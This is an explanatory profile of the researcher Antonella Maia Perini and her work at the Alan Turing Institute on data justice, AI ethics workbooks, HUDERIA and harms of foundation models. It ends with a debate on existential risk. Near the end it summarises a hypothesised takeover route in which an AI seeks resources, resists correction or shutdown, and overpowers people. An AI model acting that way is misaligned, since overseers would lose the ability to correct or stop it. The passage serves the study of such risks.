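# Antonella Maia Perini: career and work on AI ethics and governance at the Alan Turing Institute

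## Who is Antonella Maia Perini, and how did she come to AI governance?

Antonella Maia Perini is an Argentine researcher in AI ethics and governance. Her best-known works are guidance documents and papers she wrote with colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They include reports on data justice (the study of how collecting and using data distributes power, benefit and harm), workbooks on running AI projects ethically, and papers from 2024 and 2025 on which harms of AI deserve attention and why international governance has lagged. Earlier, often publishing as Antonella Perini, she worked on political participation in Latin America, internet governance, cybersecurity and YouTube's treatment of state media.

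AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use AI. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that it can serve as the base for many applications.

Almost all of Perini's published work has several authors, and the authors seldom state who did what. An Oxford report on cybersecurity, described below, is a partial exception.

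### The Alan Turing Institute and its ethics team

A group of leading British universities established the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 with government support, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of the UK's approach to AI regulation. In a slide presentation, the institute (2022) dated the launch of its public policy research programme to May 2018 and described meetings with hundreds of policymakers about what researchers should focus on. Cosmina Dorobantu had joined that January to set up the programme from scratch. It later grew to more than 40 full-time employees and more than 70 affiliated researchers, according to *Cosmina Dorobantu*, a profile on the website of ITIF, a Washington think tank.

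The programme helps public bodies use data and AI and writes ethical standards for that use. In a job advertisement, *Research Associate, AI for Government*, the institute credited the programme with co-producing the UK government's official guide to ethical and safe AI in the public sector. The advertisement also lists guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions, which the programme wrote with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. These are the institute's own descriptions, but they suggest that the programme's researchers write for officials at least as much as for other academics.

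David Leslie directs the ethics team, the programme's group for ethics and responsible innovation research. Before the Turing, he taught at Princeton's University Center for Human Values, where he took part in a 2017–2018 research collaboration on ethical dilemmas in AI governance. BMJ Research Forum's *David Leslie* also lists earlier posts at Yale, in ethics, politics and economics, and at Harvard, in social studies. None of these posts was in computer science, which may help explain why a researcher with Perini's training fitted his team.

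### From international relations to political innovation

That training began with a BA in international relations at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina, from 2006 to 2011, followed by a master's in international relations between Europe and Latin America at the University of Bologna, in 2012–2013. These dates come from *Antonella Maia Perini* on ICANNWiki, a wiki about ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. She was also an MSc student at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department, from October 2019 to August 2021, according to the institute's *Antonella Perini* page, which lists the same two earlier degrees but doesn't name the MSc. Nearly two years is long for a British master's, so she may have studied part-time.

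Perini's two named degrees are in international relations, and neither profile lists a law degree, so descriptions of her as a legal researcher do not match this record. The label may come from her later work on regulation and human rights.

Her first job was as an account strategist at Frubis, from April 2012 to July 2013. In early 2013 she also did a three-month internship at an Italian research institute on population and social policy. In July 2013 she became an editor on global development and cooperation for United Explanations, and from March 2014 to October 2015 she was a research assistant at the Centro de Investigaciones para la Transformación.

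Perini's work first involved the internet at Asuntos del Sur, a Latin American think tank. She joined in August 2015 as a research assistant on a project called #InnovaPolíticaLatam and became its co-coordinator in March 2016. The project was about "political innovation", meaning new ways of doing politics, including what citizens and activists can do with digital tools. It seems to have been closely linked to the Network of Political Innovation in Latin America, whose members met in Buenos Aires and gave the website openDemocracy a series of interviews about new political practices, building citizens' rights and the inclusive use of technology. They included Matías Bianchi, the political scientist who directed Asuntos del Sur. The introduction to his interview in *Politics recovered* describes technology as a paradox and "a space in dispute", a more guarded view than the enthusiasm for digital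 democracy that was common in those years. The interview gives a sense of the setting in which Perini worked, but she may not have shared its views.

In 2016, Bianchi, C. L. Coronado and Perini published "Transformaciones de la participación política en América Latina" ("Transformations of political participation in Latin America") in the *Revista Eletrônica de Ciência Política*. It is the only publication listed in Perini's ICANNWiki entry.

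In the same year she attended the eighth South School on Internet Governance, a training course. She also joined the Youth Observatory, a network of young people interested in internet policy, and held fellowships at YouthLACIGF, a youth forum on internet governance in Latin America and the Caribbean, and at ICANN58, one of ICANN's public meetings. These introduced her to an unusual kind of international rule-making, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. She was there to learn as a newcomer and had no role in decisions.

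### Two Oxford studies of internet users

At Oxford, Perini worked on research about what people do online. *Reconfigure* (Slupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) reported a ten-month pilot study that applied feminist action research to cybersecurity. In action research, researchers and participants work on a problem together through cycles of action and reflection. The feminist approach meant paying close attention to care, emotion and personal experience, and questioning who counts as an expert. The team wanted to know how cybersecurity changes when it starts from ordinary citizens' concerns.

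Security specialists often begin with threat modelling, which means listing what a system has to protect, who might attack it and what its defences are. Slupska and colleagues had the participants do this themselves, without the jargon. At each workshop, people first said which parts of their digital lives they most wanted to protect, what made them feel threatened and what they would like to improve. A support team then helped them make practical changes on the spot, and a group discussion followed. About 90 people took part, in groups of 10 to 12. The report gives the number of workshops as both seven and eight, but eight fits the attendance better. The team also gathered 419 responses through an online polling tool, ran four focus groups and interviewed seven participants afterwards.

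The participants' worries differed a good deal from the threats a security manual covers. They named private messages more often than financial data as the thing to protect. When asked about threats, they talked about harassment, trolling, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and targeted advertising, while very few mentioned viruses or malware. One trans participant lived in a country that did not allow them to change their legal name to match their gender identity. Their online bank displayed the old name, so every transaction could out them, a risk that a conventional threat model would probably not include. Some participants also thought their privileged backgrounds had made them complacent.

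Slupska and colleagues concluded that avoidance, lack of awareness and technical language keep people away from cybersecurity, and that working in a group makes it easier to act. They also argued that better passwords and privacy tools would have limited effect without changes in law, culture and the incentives of technology companies. The pilot is good evidence that expert threat models leave things out, since even a few cases can show that. It is weaker evidence that communal cybersecurity works better, because the support comes mostly from what people said at the workshops and in a handful of voluntary interviews. The recruitment materials were openly feminist and probably attracted sympathetic people. The team collected data on race only in the last three workshops and none on class or education, which it called a significant oversight.

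Perini's part was small. She is tenth in the Oxford Internet Institute's list of eleven authors, and a table in an earlier version of the report credits her with one of five tasks. The tasks were the grant application, writing, organising workshops, data analysis and tech support. Julia Slupska and Scarlet Dawson Duckworth, who founded the project, are credited with all five. The institute's publication page dates the report to July 2021, but Slupska and Dawson Duckworth (2021) had already presented it as new in a post on 4 February.

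In the second Oxford study, *Look Who's Watching*, Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini (2023) examined the labels that YouTube began to show US viewers on 2 February 2018 below videos from news channels with government or public funding. They studied five channels: Al Jazeera English, China's CGTN, Russia's RT, Turkey's TRT World and the US broadcaster Voice of America. They selected the most discussed videos, 88 in all, from the three days before the change and the three days after it, and coded 8,071 comments by whether the commenter supported the channel or its ideas, criticised them, or did neither. The three coders agreed well on a test sample (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

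After the label appeared, RT's videos received fewer likes, but the likelihood of a critical comment fell by 30%, and the likelihood of a comment criticising RT itself as a source fell by 70%. Bradshaw and colleagues attributed this to belief perseverance, meaning that loyal viewers dismissed a label that clashed with their opinion of the channel. TRT World, which fewer people recognise as a propaganda outlet, drew more criticism once it had a label. For Al Jazeera English and Voice of America, the amount of criticism depended on how political a video was, and the label made no clear difference.

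The figures for RT may not hold elsewhere. YouTube at first showed the label only in the United States, and the researchers could not tell where commenters lived, so they acknowledged that some comments must have come from people who never saw it. The sample also covered only six days of videos, a short enough window for one news story to change who comments. It included coverage of a Russian pilot shot down in Syria, which might well have drawn sympathetic viewers to RT with or without a label. The safer reading is that the same label can go with quite different reactions in different audiences.

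Bradshaw and colleagues also argued that platforms favour labels because these leave users to decide which information is good and relieve the company of editorial responsibility. They wanted platforms to test such measures properly and publish the results. *Reconfigure* contains much the same objection to companies that leave security to their customers. This concern with who bears the burden of a technology's failures is probably the clearest link between Perini's Oxford research and her later work on AI.

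### Joining the Turing

Perini seems to have joined the Alan Turing Institute between mid-2021 and spring 2022. The July 2021 preprint of the YouTube study by Bradshaw and colleagues lists her affiliation as the Oxford Internet Institute. Her page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Antonella Maia Perini*, dates her first publications with Leslie's team, on data justice, to April 2022. Long reports take months to write, so she probably started some time before that.

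The dblp database lists eight works she wrote with the team up to June 2024, and Leslie is the first author of seven. Perini is third of ten authors on a collection of data justice case studies, tenth of twelve on a literature review from the same month, fourth on the 2024 workbooks, and third of twelve on a 2024 conference paper about foundation models. Author order is a rough guide at best, but it suggests she did more on the case studies and the foundation model paper than on the literature review.

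The latest clear statement of her job title is the author note to the 2023 YouTube article, which lists her as a Research Associate at the Alan Turing Institute. Her last known byline is from 2025. No later source shows whether she still holds that post.

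## What did she help write for governments and practitioners?

Perini and her colleagues published the data justice reports in 2022 as part of a project called Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice. Leslie's team did the work for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which 14 countries and the European Union founded in 2020 to bring AI research and practice closer together. An expert centre in Montréal and GPAI's working group on data governance commissioned the reports. Each report carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' own, so they aren't GPAI policy.

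### Data justice and its six pillars

*Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a guide for developers with Perini as eighth of ten authors, traces the study of data justice to about 2014, when it began as a criticism of earlier data ethics. Until then, researchers had mostly treated the social effects of data as matters of privacy, individual rights, efficiency and security, and had looked for technical fixes. The newer scholars asked who gains from data collection, who loses and who decides. In 2017 Linnet Taylor combined these approaches into one framework. She defined data justice as fairness in how others see, represent and treat people because of the digital data they produce. On her account, people should have access to representation in data without losing their privacy, share in the benefits of data, choose freely which technology they use, and be able to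 challenge bias.

In the project's literature review, *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) found two faults with this first wave of scholarship. Its focus on surveillance and the data economy drew attention away from older causes of injustice, such as colonialism and racism. It also came mostly from Western academics, who defined the problems according to their own concerns. The team proposed to "relocate" the field in three ways: researchers should look beyond the world's centres of wealth (the "where"), consider struggles for social justice that predate digital technology (the "when"), and learn from activists and affected communities as well as academics (the "who").

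The authors think the meaning of data justice depends on context, so they preferred not to give a single definition of their own. They set out six pillars, or topics for people to think through in their own setting: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge.

Twelve partner organisations helped shape the pillars. Most work in Africa, Asia or Latin America, including Internet Bolivia, ITS Rio, Open Data China and CIPESA, which works on internet policy in East and Southern Africa. The partners answered an online survey and evaluated guidelines for policymakers, developers and affected communities. They also wrote reports, and the team put some of the lessons in an annex to the developers' guide.

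This arrangement addresses only part of the team's own criticism. In the literature review, Leslie and colleagues admit that trying to widen the field from inside Western academia can preserve the divisions it is meant to remove. The researchers are listed as authors, and the partner organisations are named in the acknowledgements.

### One case: a land registry in India

*Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022), the case collection with Perini as third author, divides its cases into harms and responses to harm, and tags each with the pillars it most concerns. One of the harms involves Bhoomi, a digital register of land rights, tenancies and crops in the Indian state of Karnataka, and is tagged with every pillar except participation.

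The state's revenue department first developed Bhoomi for taxation. Anyone can read the records online or at internet kiosks, as part of an effort to make official data more uniform and open. Critics argue that the register has disenfranchised Dalits, who stand at the bottom of the Hindu caste system, though it looks harmless, even admirable, by the usual tests of data ethics. Many Dalits have longstanding claims to land that never entered the official records. These claims rest on local history and other informal evidence, which doesn't fit well in a relational database because it stores facts in fixed tables, so others can dismiss or overrule the claims more easily.

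The register's openness adds to the problem. Using it takes computer skills and some experience with records, and people who have these tend to have more social power already. Property developers reportedly use it heavily. Giving everyone the same access may therefore help the stronger party find out whose title is weak.

The pillars are useful here because they cover issues that a privacy check would miss. Knowledge covers which kinds of evidence count, identity covers caste, access covers who can use the register in practice, and power and equity cover who ends up with the land. Better security or more careful data entry would do little about any of these. In another case in the collection, the Chinese food delivery platforms Ele.me and Meituan gave drivers about 30 minutes per order, including the restaurant's preparation time, and in effect penalised them for bad weather and traffic.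 That case looks easier to fix, because a change to the algorithm could remove much of the harm.

The cases are short summaries of other people's reporting and research. The team found them through its own reading, the online platform and a record of data harms from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, and it offers them as illustrations. They can show that a kind of harm exists but not how common it is. They support more strongly Leslie and colleagues' argument that activists were practising data justice before scholars had a name for it. Derechos Digitales, for example, began defending digital rights in Chile in 2005, nearly a decade before the first academic work on data justice.

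### A workbook for civil servants

The developers' guide contained principles for AI projects, which the team developed further in training material for the UK public sector. Perini is the fourth author of *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a series of eight workbooks. (The workbook's suggested citation gives 2023, but bibliographies list it under 2024.) CSAuthors, a computer science bibliography, also lists her as an author of three others in the series, two on sustainability and one on fairness.

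The series updates the government's 2019 guidance on AI ethics, as the UK's National AI Strategy recommended in 2021. Its main readers are civil servants, some of whom act as "AI Ethics Champions" and run workshops for their colleagues.

Perini and her co-authors treat every AI project as sociotechnical, meaning that people and institutions shape it along with the technology. Before any model exists, people decide whether AI is the right answer to the problem and what the model will predict. If they choose a poor stand-in for the real goal, they can build in discrimination. Leaving deprivation out of a medical model may also make it less fair. Once the system is running, staff may defer to it because it seems objective or because they fear the consequences of overruling it. The method covers the whole project because an ethics review at the end would come too late for most of these decisions.

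It has three levels. The most general consists of four values, each addressing a risk. Teams should respect people's dignity, because AI can reduce their autonomy; connect with each other openly, because AI can weaken human contact; care for everyone's wellbeing, because a system can work badly or dangerously; and protect justice and the public interest, because AI can discriminate. These are called the SUM values because they "support, underwrite, and motivate" responsible projects.

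The second level turns the values into six practical goals, the SSAFE-D principles, and attaches tasks to each.

| Principle | Goal | What the team does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sustainability | Stay alert to effects on the real world | Engages the people affected and assesses the impact on them repeatedly |
| Safety | An accurate, reliable, secure and robust system | Looks for safety risks and records how it will deal with them |
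| Accountability | Someone can answer for every step, and others can audit it | Keeps a log of the whole process |
| Fairness | At least a minimum standard of non-discrimination | Assesses bias and explains its fairness criteria in plain language |
| Explainability | Good reasons for the process and its results | Works out how to explain outputs to different groups |
| Data stewardship | Sound data, with protection and privacy | Keeps a factsheet on where the data came from and its quality |

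The third level is a template that assigns these tasks to particular stages of the project. The team uses it to produce the log, which records who is responsible for each task, when they will follow it up and how they will document it. This is probably the most useful part of the method, because a reader of the log should be able to see if a team never assessed bias.

In one 45-minute exercise, participants reconstruct the history of a model that predicts crop yields. They split into groups for design, development and deployment, and each group matches jumbled events to the right stages.

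In the design phase, the project team considers the ethical, economic and legal issues before committing any resources. It chooses crop yields as the problem, while also considering biodiversity and land use, and requests data from a government agency and farming co-operatives under legal agreements. It then notices that some soil acidity values are recorded as numbers and others as text.

During development, the team converts the text to numbers and picks linear regression, a fairly simple technique, so that it can explain the results in full. The first model fits the training data too closely, so the team removes unimportant variables and tests the model on unfamiliar data. The team also carries out a second impact assessment and writes up the results.

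During deployment, several co-operatives try the model, and the team trains its users. When a standards agency releases a new measure of water quality, the team adds it, retrains the model, and considers whether to build a new system.

The example shows that a technical decision can also be an ethical one. By choosing linear regression, the team favours explainability, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. But the example is easy, because nobody objects to the model and the sorting task has right answers. Another exercise, about a tool that detects abusive language on a public forum, leaves more room for disagreement because participants have to identify the ethical problems themselves.

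The workbook contains little evidence that the method improves AI projects. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, helped test the activities and reviewed the content, but the workbook doesn't report what the testing found. At the start of the workshop, participants mark how confident they are in their understanding of AI, and at the end they discuss whether this has changed. That could show that a session made people more confident, but not that it improved their decisions.

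### HUDERIA and human rights impact assessment

A human rights impact assessment is a structured process for finding, rating and reducing the harm a project could do to people's rights. Leslie's team helped create one for AI, called HUDERIA, for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2022) first proposed it in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, and Perini is not one of the paper's six authors. No source seems to link her to the later work either, so HUDERIA is best treated as her colleagues' work.

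*Introducing the HUDERIA* (Pak, 2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute went on to advise on the drafting in 2022 and 2023. In December 2024 the institute announced the adoption of a "Turing-developed" assessment, while the Council of Europe describes HUDERIA as its own. Both descriptions seem fair, since the researchers supplied the original proposal and an intergovernmental committee adopted the final text.

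That committee adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), and the organisation's Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. On 25 February 2026 the ministers approved the first part of the accompanying model, a set of detailed questions and examples for the first of HUDERIA's four elements:

1. Context-based risk analysis. The team describes the system and the people it may affect, then looks for risk factors in its purpose, its design and the way people will use it. The team also considers whether AI suits the problem at all. If the risks are negligible, or the team abandons the system, the assessment can stop here.
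2. Stakeholder engagement. The team works out who could suffer harm, reflects on what its own background may lead it to overlook, and consults the people affected.
3. Risk and impact assessment. The team re-examines the harms it has identified, looks for ones it missed and rates each of them.
4. Mitigation plan. The team first tries to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position. Compensation is the last resort. The plan also covers remedies and later reviews, because both the system and its surroundings will change.

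The team bases the rating on the harm's severity and probability. Severity combines scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches and how long it lasts) and reversibility (how far those people can return to their earlier situation).

For example, a system that decides who can receive social benefits might wrongly refuse a family with no savings. That harm is serious (scale), and a national system could affect many poor households (scope). Back payments could replace the lost money, but they might not undo an eviction in the meantime (reversibility). When the harm is this severe, even a fairly low probability of error could justify a high risk rating.

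The Council of Europe does not prescribe a formula for combining the four. A team can use numbers, a risk matrix or its own judgement, and it may consider both grave harm to a few people and lesser harm to many. Two teams could therefore rate the same system quite differently.

*From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, describes a pilot of HUDERIA that Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation led in 2024 and 2025. It opened with a webinar in September 2024, two months before the committee adopted the methodology, so it must have begun with a draft. Each company had a mentor with a legal focus. The products included video analytics, assistive technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma, a fitness app and a tool for filling out doctors' reports. Participants asked for more concrete examples of how to rate severity for different groups, basic human rights training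 and a way to check compliance with the EU's AI Act at the same time. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the expertise it offered in its AI sandbox, a programme for testing new systems.

Leslie helped create the method and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government, so this is not an independent evaluation. The participants' requests are still believable, because they point to gaps in the method. The claim that such assessments lead to better products has much weaker support, because Leslie and Klymchuk give no example of a product that changed after an assessment and no comparison with companies that did not do one.

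The Council of Europe has since begun to offer training. About 90 people were due to attend the first HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg in June 2025, according to the Council's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025). Its *HUDERIA Academy* describes a format in which participants spend two days applying the stages to a model case that the Turing helps to develop.

HUDERIA is voluntary, so an organisation can leave out some of its elements or ignore it entirely, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to use it. The Council of Europe defends this flexibility on the grounds that contexts, needs and capacities differ, and that a full assessment would be onerous for low-risk systems. It also wants HUDERIA to work alongside existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act. Capacity is a real constraint for small organisations. At a May 2025 panel, the head of Andorra's delegation, Jordi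 Ascensi-Sala, called for tools that would make the method accessible to small companies and municipalities, according to Digital Watch's summary, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025).

These are good reasons not to impose one procedure on everybody, but less convincing ones for leaving consultation optional when a system is high-risk and a team's blind spots could do the most damage.

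The legal duty to manage risk comes from a separate document, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. Governments that join this treaty must meet its baseline for managing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can choose their own method. HUDERIA is one option, and using it doesn't by itself prove compliance. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026, and a month later counted 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, gave no date of entry into force for the EU in entries running to June 2026, so the treaty had probably not taken effect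 by then.

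## Which harms of AI do she and her co-authors say deserve attention?

Perini's fullest account of which AI harms deserve attention is a June 2024 paper on foundation models, written with Andrés Domínguez Hernández, Shyam Krishna and others. *Mapping the individual, social and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* argued that governments were paying too much attention to technical safety and hypothetical catastrophes, and too little to harms that researchers had already documented. The group presented it in Rio de Janeiro at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. A note names the three as equal lead authors, which makes Perini's role clearer than most of her bylines do.

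The authors had in mind the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries discussed how to govern advanced AI. Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix?*, counts both among the first international initiatives specifically about generative AI.

In May 2023, many prominent figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Generative AI Poses Challenges for Europe* (2023). Writing after a year of public alarm, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues considered the research behind such claims scant and widely disputed. They described a "visibility gap" between real consequences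 and speculative risks.

### 167 papers and three levels

To show the gap, the team reviewed the academic literature in two ways. They followed citations backwards and forwards from eight core papers, which produced 64 papers. They also searched five databases for titles and abstracts that combined terms such as "foundation model" or "large language model" with "risk", "harm" or "ethic", which produced 114. Eleven papers appeared in both sets, so the total was 167.

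The researchers took keywords from each abstract and grouped them into 14 categories of harm. They then noted whether each paper mentioned or implied effects at each of three levels:

- Individual harm affects a person's body, mind, finances, dignity, reputation or rights.
- Social harm affects particular groups, the trust between people, or wider structures such as democratic institutions.
- Biospheric harm is damage to ecosystems and the planet, including its effects on the people who depend on them.

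The levels come from an earlier briefing by David Leslie and Francesca Rossi. They overlap on purpose, because one activity can cause harm at several levels. Mining silicon and rare metals for computer chips, for example, damages the environment (biospheric), can break up nearby communities (social) and can injure the miners (individual). These harms fall mostly on poor or marginalised communities in the global South, while most of the profit goes to the companies that own the models. A safety test on the finished model would not detect any of this. The example has much in common with the team's data justice work.

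A harm can also start with one person and spread. An earlier study found that a language model tended to produce violent text when a prompt contained the word "Muslim". Such text can distress the user who reads it, and if many users see it, it can feed hostility towards Muslims, including those who have never used the model.

ICTworks' *3 Types of Generative AI Risks and Harms in Foundational LLM Models* (2025) summarised the scheme for humanitarian organisations.

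### The counts, and a probable error

The table gives the paper counts that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reported for nine of the 14 categories. One paper can count in several categories and at several levels. Bias comes up in 42.5% of the 167 papers and misinformation in 26.9%. Environmental effects at the biospheric level come up in 11.4%, and value misalignment and catastrophic risk in 1.2% each.

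| Harm | Individual | Social | Biospheric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias and prejudice | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Misinformation and propaganda | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| Unreliable performance | 43 | 40 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 37 | 27 | 0 |
| Privacy | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Environmental effects | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| Misuse | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Value misalignment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Extreme or catastrophic risks | 2 | 2 | 1 |

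The biospheric figure for misuse, 19 papers, is probably a mistake. It repeats the environmental figure in the row above, and the appendix lists only 14 different papers under misuse. The number appears in both the preprint and the published version. The error makes little difference to the main argument, but the figure isn't reliable evidence that misuse of AI threatens ecosystems.

### What the counts can't show

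The number of papers on a harm doesn't measure how likely or severe that harm is. Bias is fairly easy to study, since a researcher can ask a model the same question about different groups and compare the answers. A catastrophe that hasn't happened provides no such data, so there would be few empirical papers on it even if the danger were large.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues partly accept this. In their limitations section, they describe the papers "solely as an indicator of the range of concerns" in the literature. But they also treat the low count for catastrophic risk as evidence of the visibility gap, and conclude that speculation about existential threats should not obscure other harms. That conclusion may be right, but the counts alone don't establish it.

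The method also made a low count for catastrophic risk more likely. The database search left out books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and anything from before 2018. It required a term like "foundation model", although much of the writing on catastrophe is about AI in general. The authors also put biological misuse under "misuse", even though engineered pathogens are one of the main catastrophes that people fear. They counted a 2023 paper on regulating the most advanced models to protect public safety under bias, disinformation and misuse, but not under extreme risk. Their "value misalignment" category covers only chatbot answers that clash with the user's norms and values, while researchers who worry about catastrophe usually use misalignment more broadly to mean that an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. A different scheme would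 have found more than two papers on catastrophic risk, though almost certainly still far fewer than on bias.

A larger problem is that the team coded academic papers but did not code the documents from Bletchley or the G7 in the same way. Their account of what governments were ignoring may well be accurate, but it rests on their own reading and on other critics, and the review doesn't test it.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the papers they reviewed were preprints without peer review, that all were in English, and that the review was not meant to be systematic. In their impact statement, they add that their categories may misplace some harms or miss others, and that their arguments may lose relevance as the field changes.

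The field has changed a lot since the database search ended in July 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The latest paper from the citation search is from that October. The environmental evidence is older. The authors compare the emissions from training BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to those of a transatlantic flight, and they cite a 2018 estimate that the computing power used for the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. BERT is tiny by current standards, so the comparison doesn't show how much AI affects the climate now. The studies of bias also tested models that companies have since replaced, and newer models could be more or less biased.

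### Stronger arguments for their view

The paper contains better arguments that don't depend on counting. One is that officials often weigh a technology's benefits against its harms, but the harms of foundation models are frequently hard to trace. A moderate harm to the planet that builds up slowly could affect billions of people and still be left out of the calculation, while a serious harm to a few individuals is much easier to see.

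Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point to the damage from concentrating data, computing power and skills in a handful of companies. They say Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors leave this out when they argue that the benefits of releasing large models, such as translation for neglected languages, outweigh the risk of misuse.

They also argue that the communities most harmed by AI have little say in how governments and companies design or govern it. If so, a summit's agenda will tend to reflect the worries of the people who attend. Some harms may also become hard to reverse once societies depend on a particular infrastructure, which is a reason to deal with them early.

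The best outside support comes from Cheung (2025). *Generative AI, generating crisis* examines how fears about existential threats affected policymaking after late 2022, and finds that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a sense of crisis and a description of AI as a threat to humanity. This supports the claim that warnings of catastrophe can change what a government does. But the study covers only one country, and a change of approach doesn't show that bias or pollution received less attention than they otherwise would have. The release of ChatGPT would probably have pushed ministers to act anyway.

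### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. Participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Across the three experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

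People who read about catastrophe became more likely to think AI could cause one. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and participants in general rated those harms as more likely than existential ones. But in the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051) and did not appear in the larger third experiment.

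This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because the participants read a few headlines once and could worry about everything without having to choose, whereas a summit has a limited agenda and a regulator a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and expertise as open questions.

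In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed the logic of the distraction argument. Critics often claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues replied that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm, and that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. They also noted that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the extinction statement alongside technology executives. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so the group is not neutral, but their point about causation seems right.

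British policy in 2025 is another reason to doubt a simple trade-off. The UK moved away from AI safety that year, in line with new American priorities, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Both governments also refused to sign the statement from that year's AI summit in Paris, whose call for inclusive and sustainable AI was close to what Perini and her co-authors wanted. If fear of catastrophe had been the main thing keeping present harms off the agenda, those harms should have received more attention as the fear faded. Economic and geopolitical competition may draw attention away from both concerns, and the paper's conclusion lists private interests and geopolitical priorities among the causes of the visibility gap.

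Campaigners who fear extinction may also have practical reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### The case for attention to catastrophe

People who want governments to prepare for catastrophe don't have to show that one is likely. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, bases this argument on a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths.

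Price, a philosopher, compares the debate to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk nearer one in 100. For AI, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. That figure is based on informed guesses, and the true probability could be far lower, but it would have to be about 500,000 times lower to meet Price's limit.

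One objection is that this reasoning could justify banning almost anything if someone imagines a bad enough outcome. Price accepts that the objection has force in general, but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

Proponents also describe how a catastrophe could happen. Swoboda and colleagues set out two routes, drawing on Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others. In one, AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons. The other is a loss of control:

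1. Developers can't specify exactly what they want, so they give a system goals that differ from their own.
2. Continuing to operate and gaining resources would help with almost any goal, so the system is likely to pursue these too.
3. When people try to correct it or switch it off, it resists.
4. If it has become far more capable than people, it succeeds.

Each step is open to doubt, and the last depends on a system that does not yet exist. But under Price's rule, governments could set the argument aside only if the doubts were very strong.

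Nothing here requires them to neglect bias or mining. Price thinks good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk. His rule also supports Perini and her co-authors on ecological harm, where the possible damage is large and the evidence incomplete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that present political and social harms could make other existential risks worse. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophe. The committee wanted policymakers to concentrate on nearer threats such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

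### Misalignment in real systems

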